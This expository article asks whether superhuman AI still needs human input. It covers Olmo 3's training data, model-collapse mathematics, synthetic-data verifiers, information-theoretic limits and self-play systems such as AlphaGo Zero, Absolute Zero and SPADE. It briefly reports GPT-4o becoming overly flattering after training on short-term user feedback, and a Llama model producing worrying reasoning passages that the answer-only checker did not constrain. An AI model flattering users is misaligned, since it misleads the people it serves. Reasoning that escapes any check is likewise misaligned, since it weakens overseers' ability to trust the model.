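# Whether human input remains necessary for AI systems that surpass human ability

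## What counts as human input and what it would mean to need it

Human input to an AI system is whatever people contribute to building and running it, including the text it learns from, the examples and ratings that shape its answers, the problems it practises on, the goals its makers set, and the power and money that keep it running. The language models behind today's chatbots have drawn on most or all of these. People disagree about whether systems that surpass human ability would still need them. Some expect such systems to learn from their own work, from other AI systems and from the physical world, and to need little of what people could tell them. Others expect the need for human input to last, and some theorists conclude that human institutions such as markets and governments will last with it.

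Much of the dispute depends on what "input" and "necessary" mean. "Input" can refer to a novel from 1870, a contractor's rating from last week or an electricity bill. Human signal is the part of input that consists of information (text, examples, ratings, tasks, checks, goals), while chips and electricity are labour and material. "Necessary" is more ambiguous, since it can mean at least three things.

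### One model, from raw text to release

Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published nearly everything that went into its language model Olmo 3, so it is a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program shows the model a passage of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (32 billion numbers in the larger version) to make the token the author wrote slightly more probable. The pretraining data total 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters are from web pages, 14% from academic documents, 7% from computer code, and small amounts from mathematics and Wikipedia. People wrote nearly all of it, though a web crawl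 that runs to the end of 2024 must include some machine-written pages. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not consistently answer questions.

Other models enter early. A shorter second stage uses 100 billion tokens, and more than half of them are synthetic data. For one portion the team took the 7,500 training problems of a well-known mathematics test and had a model write 100 similar problems for each. (Repeated training on model output carries a risk of its own, model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety.)

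The model next learns to imitate worked examples, each a request followed by a good answer. The larger Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.25 million of them. About 76,000 of the requests came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. Models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers. OpenAI's description of how it updates ChatGPT also mentions ideal responses "written by humans or existing models".

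Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with trial and error. The model produces several answers to one request, a verifier scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on human judgments. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and that model then scores far more answers than the raters could read. Ordinary users can supply ratings too, but a rating records what somebody liked at that moment, which may not be what serves them. OpenAI has used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT this way, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

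Olmo 3's preference training used no human raters. For each of 200,000 requests, the team took one answer from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and one from a Qwen model about a fiftieth its size. They labelled the strong model's answer as better and trained Olmo 3 to favour it. At that stage, training Olmo 3 to imitate the strong model's answers made it worse, but training it on the contrast between better and worse answers still helped. Human ratings may have influenced Olmo 3 indirectly, if they were used to tune the Qwen models.

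The last stage was reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 tasks. For mathematics, a program compared the model's answer with a reference answer. For code, it ran tests, many of which a model had written. For open-ended chat, a judge model, Qwen 3 32B, graded each response from 0 to 1. The human work was choosing the tasks and designing the verifiers, meaning the rules for comparing answers, the standard a test had to meet, and the judge's instructions.

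This tuning uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the smaller Olmo 3's pretraining text at 23.7 terabytes and its post-training data (everything after the base model) at 180 gigabytes, less than a hundredth as much.

Someone also has to decide what a model is for. The Olmo team chose which skills to target, removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, and ran informal "vibe tests" on candidate versions before choosing among them. Anthropic tunes its Claude models towards values it has set down in a document called Claude's constitution. People also keep some decisions for themselves after a model is released. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that booked tables and bought tickets but handed control back to the user for passwords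 and payment details.

Training Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. People also made those chips, supplied the power and paid for the training.

Commercial models use the same kinds of input, with more hired labour. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists crawled web pages, partners' data, users' interactions with its products, the output of its earlier models, and material that experienced professionals made to represent real work. Anthropic pays workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models in tests, according to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas.

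### Better at one task, or at all of them

A chess program that beats the world champion surpasses human ability at chess but can't write a letter. People discussing "superhuman" AI often shift from this narrow meaning to a much wider one, in which a system outperforms the best people at every task people can do.

A system that is superhuman at one task can rely on people for everything else, from setting its problems to repairing its cooling equipment. A system better at all tasks, including physical ones, would also be better at writing textbooks, grading essays, designing tests and running power stations. No human input would then be necessary merely because people do it well, though people might still be cheaper for some of it. Input that matters because of whose it is, such as a person's report of what she likes or her consent, could still be necessary. Greater skill does not obviously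 replace these, even if a good enough predictor could often guess the report.

### Three claims that share a word

The claim that AI needs human input may mean that AI needs it to reach human level, to keep improving beyond that level, or to serve people. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. If an engineer has built a machine that bakes sponge cakes and set its goal, for example, we can ask what the machine needs from people after that.

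Suppose a machine bakes cakes for customers who care only about lightness, which a sensor measures exactly. Mixing flour, eggs and sugar at random would take practically forever to produce a cake, so the machine needs human recipes to reach the level of a pastry chef. After that it needs no human input, because it can use the sensor alone to make ever lighter cakes, which are exactly what the customers want.

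If the machine instead has fast, inexpensive trials and a cruder sensor that detects only raw, burnt or collapsed cakes, it can work its way up to the standard of a competent baker without seeing a recipe. Above that standard, the sensor gives every cake the same reading. Only human tasters can tell which cakes are better, so the machine needs them to improve further. But the canteen that buys the cakes needs only cakes of that standard, so it can serve its customers well without the tasters.

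In another case, the trials are still fast and the sensor is exact again, but the customers care about taste. The machine soon makes lighter cakes than anyone ever has, without human help, but they taste of nothing. It needed no human input to reach or surpass human ability at making cakes light, but it does need human input to make cakes that people enjoy.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI should improve mainly by learning from the consequences of its actions rather than from human data. They contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe on paper with someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, and they count the eater's report as a signal from the world. They still see a role for human input in AI that serves people, where users state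 goals and give feedback, and "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning".

The sensor and the taster both give the machine information it could not have worked out alone, but only the taster is a person. Evidence that a system needs information from outside itself therefore does not by itself show that it needs human input.

### Stock and flow

Human input can be a stock, which people have already produced and the developer already holds, or a flow, which people must keep supplying. The copy of Wikipedia in Olmo 3's training data is part of a stock. It dates from March 2023, so training would have gone ahead unchanged if every Wikipedia editor had resigned the following month.

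Human input could give people continuing influence only if AI systems needed an ongoing flow of it. A developer can copy text at almost no cost and use the same copy for every later model, so its writers cannot take it back by refusing to write more, however essential it was. A court might make the developer pay, but then the court would hold the leverage. People who supply a flow can stop or ask for something in return, though even this may give them little influence. ChatGPT users supply OpenAI with a flow of conversations, and the company would not notice if any one of them left. Suppliers have influence only if they can withhold the flow together and the developer has no substitute.

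The kinds of human input sort unevenly on this test. Nearly all the signal in Olmo 3 came out of stock.

| Kind of human input | What people supplied for Olmo 3 | Stock or flow |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Web pages, papers, code, encyclopedia articles | Stock, though it goes out of date |
| Worked examples | Requests, some from real users; models wrote the answers | Mostly stock |
| Ratings | No raters in preference training; informal tests by staff | A small flow |
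| Tasks and environments | Mathematics, coding and exam problems | Stock, which models then multiplied |
| Design of verifiers | Comparison rules, standards for tests, instructions for the judge | Reusable; fresh work for new kinds of task |
| Goals and authority | Choice of skills, filters and final version | Flow, for as long as people keep the decision |
| Physical upkeep | Chips, power, staff, money | Flow |

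### How a learner can exceed its teachers

A model that learns by imitating people cannot outperform the best of them if it imitates them perfectly. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. If there are *k* experts and expert *i* earns an average reward of *R*(*f*ᵢ), a model that reproduces their combined behaviour exactly earns the mean of those rewards, (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ), which cannot be larger than the largest of them.

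A model can outperform the people it learned from if it doesn't imitate them exactly. Suppose ten weak chess players face the same position, four find the right move, and the other six make six different mistakes. A model that imitates them exactly finds the right move four times in ten, while one that always plays the most probable move finds it every time. Engineers control how strongly a model favors the most probable move with a setting called temperature, and a low temperature amounts to a plurality vote among everyone in the training data.

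Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can outperform the people it learns from, using models that saw only the moves and results of human games on the chess site Lichess. Two models, one trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1300, reached a rating of about 1500 at very low temperature. A third, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not exceed its sources, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data. The first two models outperformed the players they learned from but remained well below strong human players, who are rated far above 1500.

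Voting also fails where people share a mistake. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two routes that do not depend on voting, and tests them on invented facts that no model could have seen before. Voting did well when errors were independent. With 100 simulated experts, each correct on only about a fifth of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. When experts share misconceptions, a model can still do better than any of them if each writes mostly about what they know, as lawyers write more about law than other people do. A model can also combine facts that no single source had together, such as one expert's knowledge of where a woman works and another's of which city that firm is in. Each route requires sources that differ from one another.

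A more ambitious argument is that predicting what people write can require knowing more than they do. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that must predict the next position of Mars in the notebooks of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but a model that found them would predict his entries better, so training would favour it. This seems right in principle. The page acknowledges that models trained on orbital paths have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, though a later note adds that AI systems have begun to do new mathematics.

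The opposing view is that all of this only rearranges what people already have. On the forum LessWrong, bturtel argues that teaching an AI everything people know might bring it to human level, but that without exploration and feedback from reality it "remains a reflection of human knowledge". Silver and Sutton argue similarly that an AI that learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that reading more would not have corrected it. People got past such ideas by experimenting. They add that a human judge limits a system, because the system cannot discover a strategy that the judge fails to appreciate. A commenter on bturtel's post replies that existing records almost certainly hold patterns no one has noticed, since nobody has read them all together. It is unknown how far a system could get on those patterns alone, and the chess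 result does not answer this because it was well inside the human range.

Both sides accept that AI systems can surpass human ability through practice. AlphaZero surpassed the best human players of chess and Go by playing against itself. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step.

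## What the mathematics says about training on a model's own outputs

AlphaProof generated most of its own training material, but a program checked every step and so controlled what the system learned from. Without such a check, a model that trains on its own outputs also reproduces its mistakes. Statisticians have worked out the effects exactly in simple cases, where the model is a bell curve or a straight line rather than a network with billions of parameters.

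### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose the heights of a population follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. It is completely described by its mean μ and its variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. A statistician measures *n* people and fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those measurements most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance of the measurements from x̄. She then discards the measurements, has a computer draw *n* new heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

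On average the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. The sample average sits in the middle of the points that produced it, so those points lie closer to it than to the true mean. The exact relation is

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

The left side has an expected value of nσ². The last term has an expected value of σ², because an average of *n* measurements has variance σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by *n* gives an expected fitted variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². Every round multiplies the variance by the same factor, so after *k* rounds

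E[σₖ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ σ²

With *n* = 100, the variance shrinks by 1% each round. About 37% is left after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500, when the heights the computer generates are almost identical. The mean also drifts, because each round adds a small random error that later rounds don't correct.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias but doesn't stop the shrinkage. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the first prominent demonstration of model collapse, includes a proof that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. An investment that gains or loses 50% with equal probability breaks even on average, but one gain and one loss leave 75 cents of each dollar. Similarly, the corrected variance grows very large in a few runs, which holds the average steady, while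 it shrinks in almost all the others. For the same reason, the 37% above is too high for a typical run, which keeps only about 13%.

How long this takes depends on the sample size. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the probability of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) still exceeding a small value ε after *k* rounds satisfies

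Pr(σₖ > ε) ≤ (σ₀/ε) · exp(−k/(4n − 1))

so the number of rounds to collapse grows roughly in proportion to *n*. They also treated the case of words. If a word happens not to appear in one round's sample, its fitted probability is zero and no later round can bring it back. A word that occurred λ times in the original text survives *k* rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). For a word with 1,000 occurrences, survival through 100 rounds is nearly certain, while for a word with ten the guarantee is only about 10%. Rare things therefore disappear first. Shumailov and colleagues call this early model collapse, and they call the later state, in which little variety remains, late model collapse.

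These bounds are less alarming than the word "collapse" suggests, because modern training sets contain trillions of tokens. At that size, sampling error alone would take an impractical number of rounds of training to remove anything common.

### The first test on a language model

Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be too simple to represent its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. Larger samples don't fix either problem.

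All three errors could occur in their experiment with a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The tuned model then wrote a continuation for each 64-token block of the articles, the next generation was trained on those continuations, and so on for nine generations. They scored each generation on real articles by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Tuning on real text had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, it rose only slightly.

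Even the worst of these models remained far better than the untuned one. The team also generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations, so some of the unusual text was lost before the next model was trained. The experiment still shows that a real language model can degrade in a few rounds, much faster than expected from sampling error alone.

### Keeping the old data

A developer training a new model still has the text that trained the last one, so it would be odd to throw the original data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if each round adds its synthetic data to the earlier data instead of replacing it.

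The analysis uses linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs. Each real data point has *d* inputs, *x*, and an outcome y = x·w\* + noise, where w\* is the list of true weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from *T* real points. It then generates new outcomes for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model trains on those. Here *n* is the number of rounds, not samples. The error below is the expected squared error on new real cases, minus the part due to unavoidable noise.

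If each round's data replace the previous round's, the error is

E(replace) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

a result that Gerstgrasser and colleagues take from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe. If the data accumulate, it is

E(accumulate) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ σ²d/(T − d − 1) × π²/6

When each round's outputs replace the earlier training data, every round adds the same amount of squared error to the total. If the outputs are added to the earlier data instead, those from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set. Their noise moves the weights by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times what one round adds under replacement.

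The difference is large even in a small example with ten inputs, 111 real data points and noise with variance 1, where the first model's error is 0.1.

| What each round trains on | How the error grows | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The latest outputs only, always the same number | In proportion to the number of rounds | 10 |
| The latest outputs only, in numbers that grow with each round | Like the logarithm of the number of rounds | About 0.5 |
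| All data so far, including the originals | Never exceeds 1.64 times the first error | 0.16 |

Adding more synthetic data each round can limit the error even without the original data, but the amount has to grow very quickly. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance of a repeatedly fitted normal distribution still goes to zero if the sample grows only linearly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that if the sample doubles every round, the error in estimating a mean settles at twice the error of the first estimate, but by the twentieth round the sample is about a million times its original size.

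None of these schemes produces a model better than the first one, so none achieves the self-improvement people imagine when they think of AI learning without humans. Accumulating data only limits the damage to a factor of 1.64.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison on language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on a collection of simple children's stories. Error rose with each round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. Keeping the original data set therefore prevented collapse, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated it.

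Accumulating data gives only partial protection. In the same paper, a model that generated pictures of faces still got worse, though more slowly, and stopped producing details such as glasses. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that adding a small fixed share each round is not enough. This is compatible with the minor loss Shumailov and colleagues saw with a 10% share, because a slow decline can look minor over nine rounds.

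Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, found another way accumulation can fail. Researchers with thousands of candidate variables often keep only those most strongly related to the outcome and then fit a model to them. When the outcomes are pseudo-labels, which are unchecked answers from an earlier model, the ranking of variables drifts from round to round, and a variable that matters can drop off the list. Later models then can't use that variable, however well they are fitted.

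Zhang and Chen tested repeated pseudo-labelling on a data set with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements. Under three selection rules, the chosen variables drifted away from those that would have been chosen using real labels. Models that used the drifted selection predicted worse, even after being refitted on real labels. Keeping a fixed share of real labels reduced the problem. Accumulating data avoids it only if the relevant variables still rank above the others when the labels are pooled, because a larger sample cannot correct a ranking that has already reversed.

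### What a verifier adds

Developers rarely train on raw output. The Olmo team, for instance, used tests and reference answers to score its model's output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this practice, again in linear regression, with a verifier that may be wrong.

Write θ\* for the true weights. The verifier has an approximate idea of them, consisting of a centre θ_c and a radius *r*, and the truth lies somewhere within that radius. A model fitted to a little real data generates synthetic points, and the verifier accepts a point (x, y) if

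|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where σ_c is an allowance for ordinary noise. The model never receives θ_c or *r*. It only gets back the points that passed, and it retrains on those. The distance between θ_c and θ\* is the verifier's bias.

Filtering removes points far from plausible values, which reduces the random part of the error, but it also pulls the estimate towards θ_c, which adds a systematic error if θ_c differs from the true value. One round of retraining therefore helps if the verifier's bias is small compared with the random error in the first estimate, and if enough synthetic points pass. A model that started from very little real data can gain the most.

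Over many rounds the pull wins. For a suitable arrangement of inputs, Yi and colleagues prove that after *k* rounds

E‖θ̂ₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ̂₀ − θ_c‖² + a noise term

where θ̂ₖ is the current estimate and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The estimate then ends up at θ_c, wherever that is. Without a verifier there is no such pull, and each estimate is just the previous one plus noise.

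Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's centre is 10.2 and the first estimate is 10.5. Retraining moves the estimate towards 10.2 and cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.2, where it stays. If the first estimate had been 10.1, the same process would have doubled the error to 0.2. With an unbiased verifier, the estimate would approach 10. Making the verifier stricter speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final value.

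Two of the experiments by Yi and colleagues follow this pattern, and in both the verifier in effect passed on some of the contents of a human data set through its choice of which outputs to keep. In one, an image generator started from 500 pictures of handwritten digits and was retrained 40 times on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. Its score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, reached 21.2, against 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. The verifier had been trained on the same 60,000 pictures. In the other experiment, a small language model wrote summaries of news articles, and the team kept those that shared the most words with reference summaries by journalists. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while an unfiltered version did not improve.

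Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, gave the verifier exact knowledge, so that it accepts a generated answer only if the answer lies within a tolerance δ of the true value. Their model estimates *d* weights from *n* real points and then generates *m* synthetic answers, adding random noise of typical size s to each. Without a verifier, the error after retraining is of the order

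d/n + ds²/m

The first term is the error the model already had, and the second is new error from the noise. If the verifier's tolerance is well below the noise and it accepts enough samples, the inherited error shrinks to the order of (d/n)(δ/s)⁴, so halving the tolerance cuts it to about a sixteenth. The effect of the initial error falls geometrically over repeated rounds.

Adding noise to a model's answers can help it learn. Some of the noisy answers are nearer the truth than the model's own best guess, and the verifier keeps those. If the noise is smaller than the tolerance, and the tolerance is smaller than the model's typical error, most of the answers that pass are to questions the model could already handle. Retraining on them leaves the inherited error about where it was, even if the verifier has access to every correct answer.

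Stricter checking can also increase error when developers tune only some of a large model's parameters, as they often do to save money. In the corresponding version of the regression problem, tightening the tolerance can lower the error at first and then raise it, because too few samples pass to average out the mistakes that come from the frozen weights.

### Can computation add information about the world?

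There is a more general argument that seems to settle the matter without any of this detail. It rests on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let *W* be some feature of the world, *D* a set of data about it, and *M* anything computed from *D*, with or without the help of random numbers. Then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

Here I(*A*; *B*), the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which learning *B* reduces uncertainty about *A*. A model is computed from its data, and its outputs are computed from the model, so however much text it generates, that text cannot contain more information about the world than the original data did. This seems to imply that a model can't learn anything from its own outputs.

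This is right for facts. If an election took place after a model's training data ended, the model can write any number of essays about the result and still only be guessing. The bell curve is an even clearer case. The first fitted mean and variance already contained all the information the measurements gave about μ and σ², so refitting could not add any. The inequality rules out a gain of information but does not require a loss. The loss came from discarding the measurements and sampling afresh, which is why keeping the measurements helps.

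But mutual information does not measure the work needed to find an answer. If someone publishes the product of two 300-digit primes, anyone who has the product already has, in the theorem's sense, all the information about the primes, because only one pair fits. Yet no known method could find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. A program that did find them would be an extraordinary achievement, even though it would have gained zero bits of information.

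Chess is similar. The rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so someone who knows them has all the information needed to play well and lacks only the computation to work out the moves. The same is true of mathematical axioms and their consequences. In such fields, the data-processing inequality places no useful limit on how much a system can improve by practising on problems it creates, which helps explain why self-play has done best in games.

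Most practical questions involve both kinds of ignorance. Johannes Kepler worked out the laws of planetary motion from Brahe's notebooks, but he could not have found the moons of Jupiter in those notebooks, because discovering them took a telescope. An AI system asked whether a new drug will damage the liver can reason from known chemistry, perhaps much better than people can, but at some point the answer depends on facts about livers that nobody has recorded.

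The same distinction, on a smaller scale, explains why self-training sometimes helps without any outside signal. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies regression with more weights than data points, where the first model fits noise along with the real pattern. Repeatedly refitting the model to its own predictions first removes noise and then starts to erase the pattern, so the error falls and later rises. The paper also gives a way to choose the stopping point without any outside check. The gain is limited because it comes from making better use of the original data.

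The inequality no longer limits the model when a verifier adds information of its own, because the model is then not computed from *D* alone. But a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so 100,000 verdicts carry at most 12.5 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of plain text. Verdicts are therefore a poor substitute for text when teaching a model facts, but they can be enough if the model could already produce the right answer and the verdicts only have to identify which of its attempts was right.

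### Where the outside signal can come from

In these theorems, a model can improve on what its original data can support only if it gets a signal from outside the loop that depends on the truth. The proofs don't require that signal to come from a person. A sensor could supply it, as in the cake example, and so could a program that runs code. Yi and colleagues say that their verifier can be "a human or a better model". A better model must have got its information from somewhere, and in the handwriting experiment it came from an existing set of tens of thousands of digits written by people, not from continuing human input.

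A stock of past observations is enough in these theorems partly because what the model is trying to learn never changes. Language, prices and tastes do change, so a developer who wants a model to keep up with them needs new observations, however carefully it has preserved the old ones. Yi and colleagues also concede that natural language may have no single "true model" to converge on, and no theorem discussed here covers a large neural network. New observations of how people talk or what they like have to come from people, whether someone asks them or just watches what they do.

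## Experiments in which rules or software supply the feedback

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. AlphaGo had begun by imitating moves from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and used no human games. Its only outside signal was the rules of Go, yet it became much stronger than AlphaGo.

### Learning a game from its rules

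*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop. It has four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position. It gives each possible move a probability *p* and estimates the result as a value *v* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).
2. A search program follows the consequences of promising moves, using the network's guesses to decide where to look. After 1,600 such probes it produces new probabilities π, which favour the moves that held up best.
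3. The program picks a move using π and does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules then give the result *z*, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves towards π and *v* moves towards *z*.

Step 4 makes this quantity as small as possible, along with a penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

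The search lets the program improve on its own play. A move that looks good at first may lose a group of stones six moves later, and the search can find this by applying the rules. The network then learns to predict the search's results without searching, which makes the next search better. As in chess, the rules already determine which moves are good, so repeating this process adds only computation.

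After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. The DeepMind team also trained a similar network to imitate expert human players. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was a weaker player.

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018) that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after four hours of training, during which 5,000 specialised chips generated the practice games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

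People still supplied the rules, the scoring, the board representation, the network design and the search algorithm before the first game. After that, neither program needed any information from a person.

### Problems that a computer can check

Go suits this kind of learning unusually well because the rules determine who won, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of exactly its own strength. A language model has neither advantage, so something has to set it problems, check its answers, and keep the problems hard enough to learn from but not too hard to solve.

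In the last stage of Olmo 3's training, programs checked many of the answers, but people had chosen the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model alternates between writing problems and solving them, and a Python interpreter checks its work.

The proposer writes a short program and an input for it, such as a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, with the input 3, 1, 3. Python runs the program and gets 1, 3. The solver can then be given one of three kinds of problem. It may see the program and the input and have to predict the output. It may see the program and the output and have to find an input that produces that output, so 3, 1 would be as correct as 3, 1, 3. Or it may see several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and have to write the program, which Python then tests on examples the solver has not seen.

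The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate *s* over several attempts:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

If the solver attempts each problem eight times, the proposer earns 0.875 for a problem solved once, 0.125 for one solved seven times, and nothing for one solved every time or never. This encourages problems matched to the solver's ability, roughly as an equal opponent in Go provides a suitable challenge. The proposer can't make a wrong answer count as correct, because it chooses the program and the input while Python determines the output. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions, or give different results when run twice.

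The starting models were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had already been pretrained on a very large amount of text and code. Apart from this data, Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input, and they say the model could have started without it. They compared the trained models with others from the same family that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on human-selected problems. All the models below have about 7 billion parameters, and the scores are average percentages on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks.

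| Model | Curated problems used in reinforcement learning | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before self-play | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000, coding | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ | 57,000, mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000, both | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

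Absolute Zero has the best overall score because it does fairly well in both coding and mathematics. Its lead in coding is only 0.3 points, too small to mean much, and two of the models trained on human problems are clearly better at mathematics. The rivals also started from different versions of Qwen2.5 and used different training methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of removing human problems. Comparing the same model before and after self-play avoids these differences, and the gain there is about 10 points.

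Most of that gain was in mathematics, although the model practised only on code. It probably didn't learn much new mathematics from Python. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had tuned in the usual way, scored 37.0 on the same tests, so models in this family could already do much of this mathematics once training had taught them to use what they knew. The gain also varied with the starting model. It rose from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model to more than 13 for one with 14 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-selected mathematics problems.

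Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the Llama version sometimes produced worrying passages of reasoning on the way to its answers. Python checks the answer and puts no constraint on how the model gets there. (R-Zero and G-Zero, two related systems, go further and have the model grade itself.)

### Where new problems come from

Absolute Zero's designers fixed its three kinds of problem in advance. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes whole environments, which are programs that respond to each action and keep score. A simple example is a word-guessing game that picks a secret word, reports which letters of each guess are right and ends after six tries. The same model acts as both the designer, which writes a game, and the agent, which learns by playing it.

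The designer also writes a hint for each game. The agent plays 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it, and the designer's reward is based on the difference:

regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one generated game about audio settings, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a regret of 0.35. Regret is near zero both for games the agent has mastered and for impossible games, because the hint makes no difference in either case. In practice, regret makes up 40% of the designer's reward, and the other 60% depends on how close the agent's win rate is to the 40–60% range.

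The largest model in the experiment, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. In two controls, the same model reached 53.0 when it trained on 400 environments that people had engineered, and 51.4 when it trained on games it had written beforehand and never updated. So changing the games as the agent improved was useful.

SPADE's margin over the human-built environments is less impressive than it looks. It was 5.3 points for the largest model but under 2 for the two smaller ones, and the largest model's margin was wide partly because the human-built set made that model worse at competition mathematics. SPADE's own gains in competition mathematics were about one point. Its largest gains, up to 18 points, were on puzzles that resemble the generated games. A second version, in which the designer wrote simulated software tools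 instead of games, also produced larger gains on tests that resembled the training.

A model can write its own verifier for a game because the code defines what counts as winning. But if the game is meant to model physics, the code may get the physics wrong and still run in Python.

SPADE also depended on human writing. Before writing each game, the designer received a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents taken from web pages, forums and textbooks. Liu and colleagues scored the variety of the games, where values near 1 mean the games are all different and values near 0 mean they are nearly all alike. The score was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them. It was 0.70 when they kept the documents but removed the designer's training and its memory of past games, so the variety came from the documents.

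This is related to model collapse, and a perfect verifier doesn't prevent it, because a thousand nearly identical games can all run correctly. The designer lacked a source of ideas outside itself. Here the ideas came from human documents, but the result doesn't show that only human documents could have provided them. The 15,000 documents were also a very small collection.

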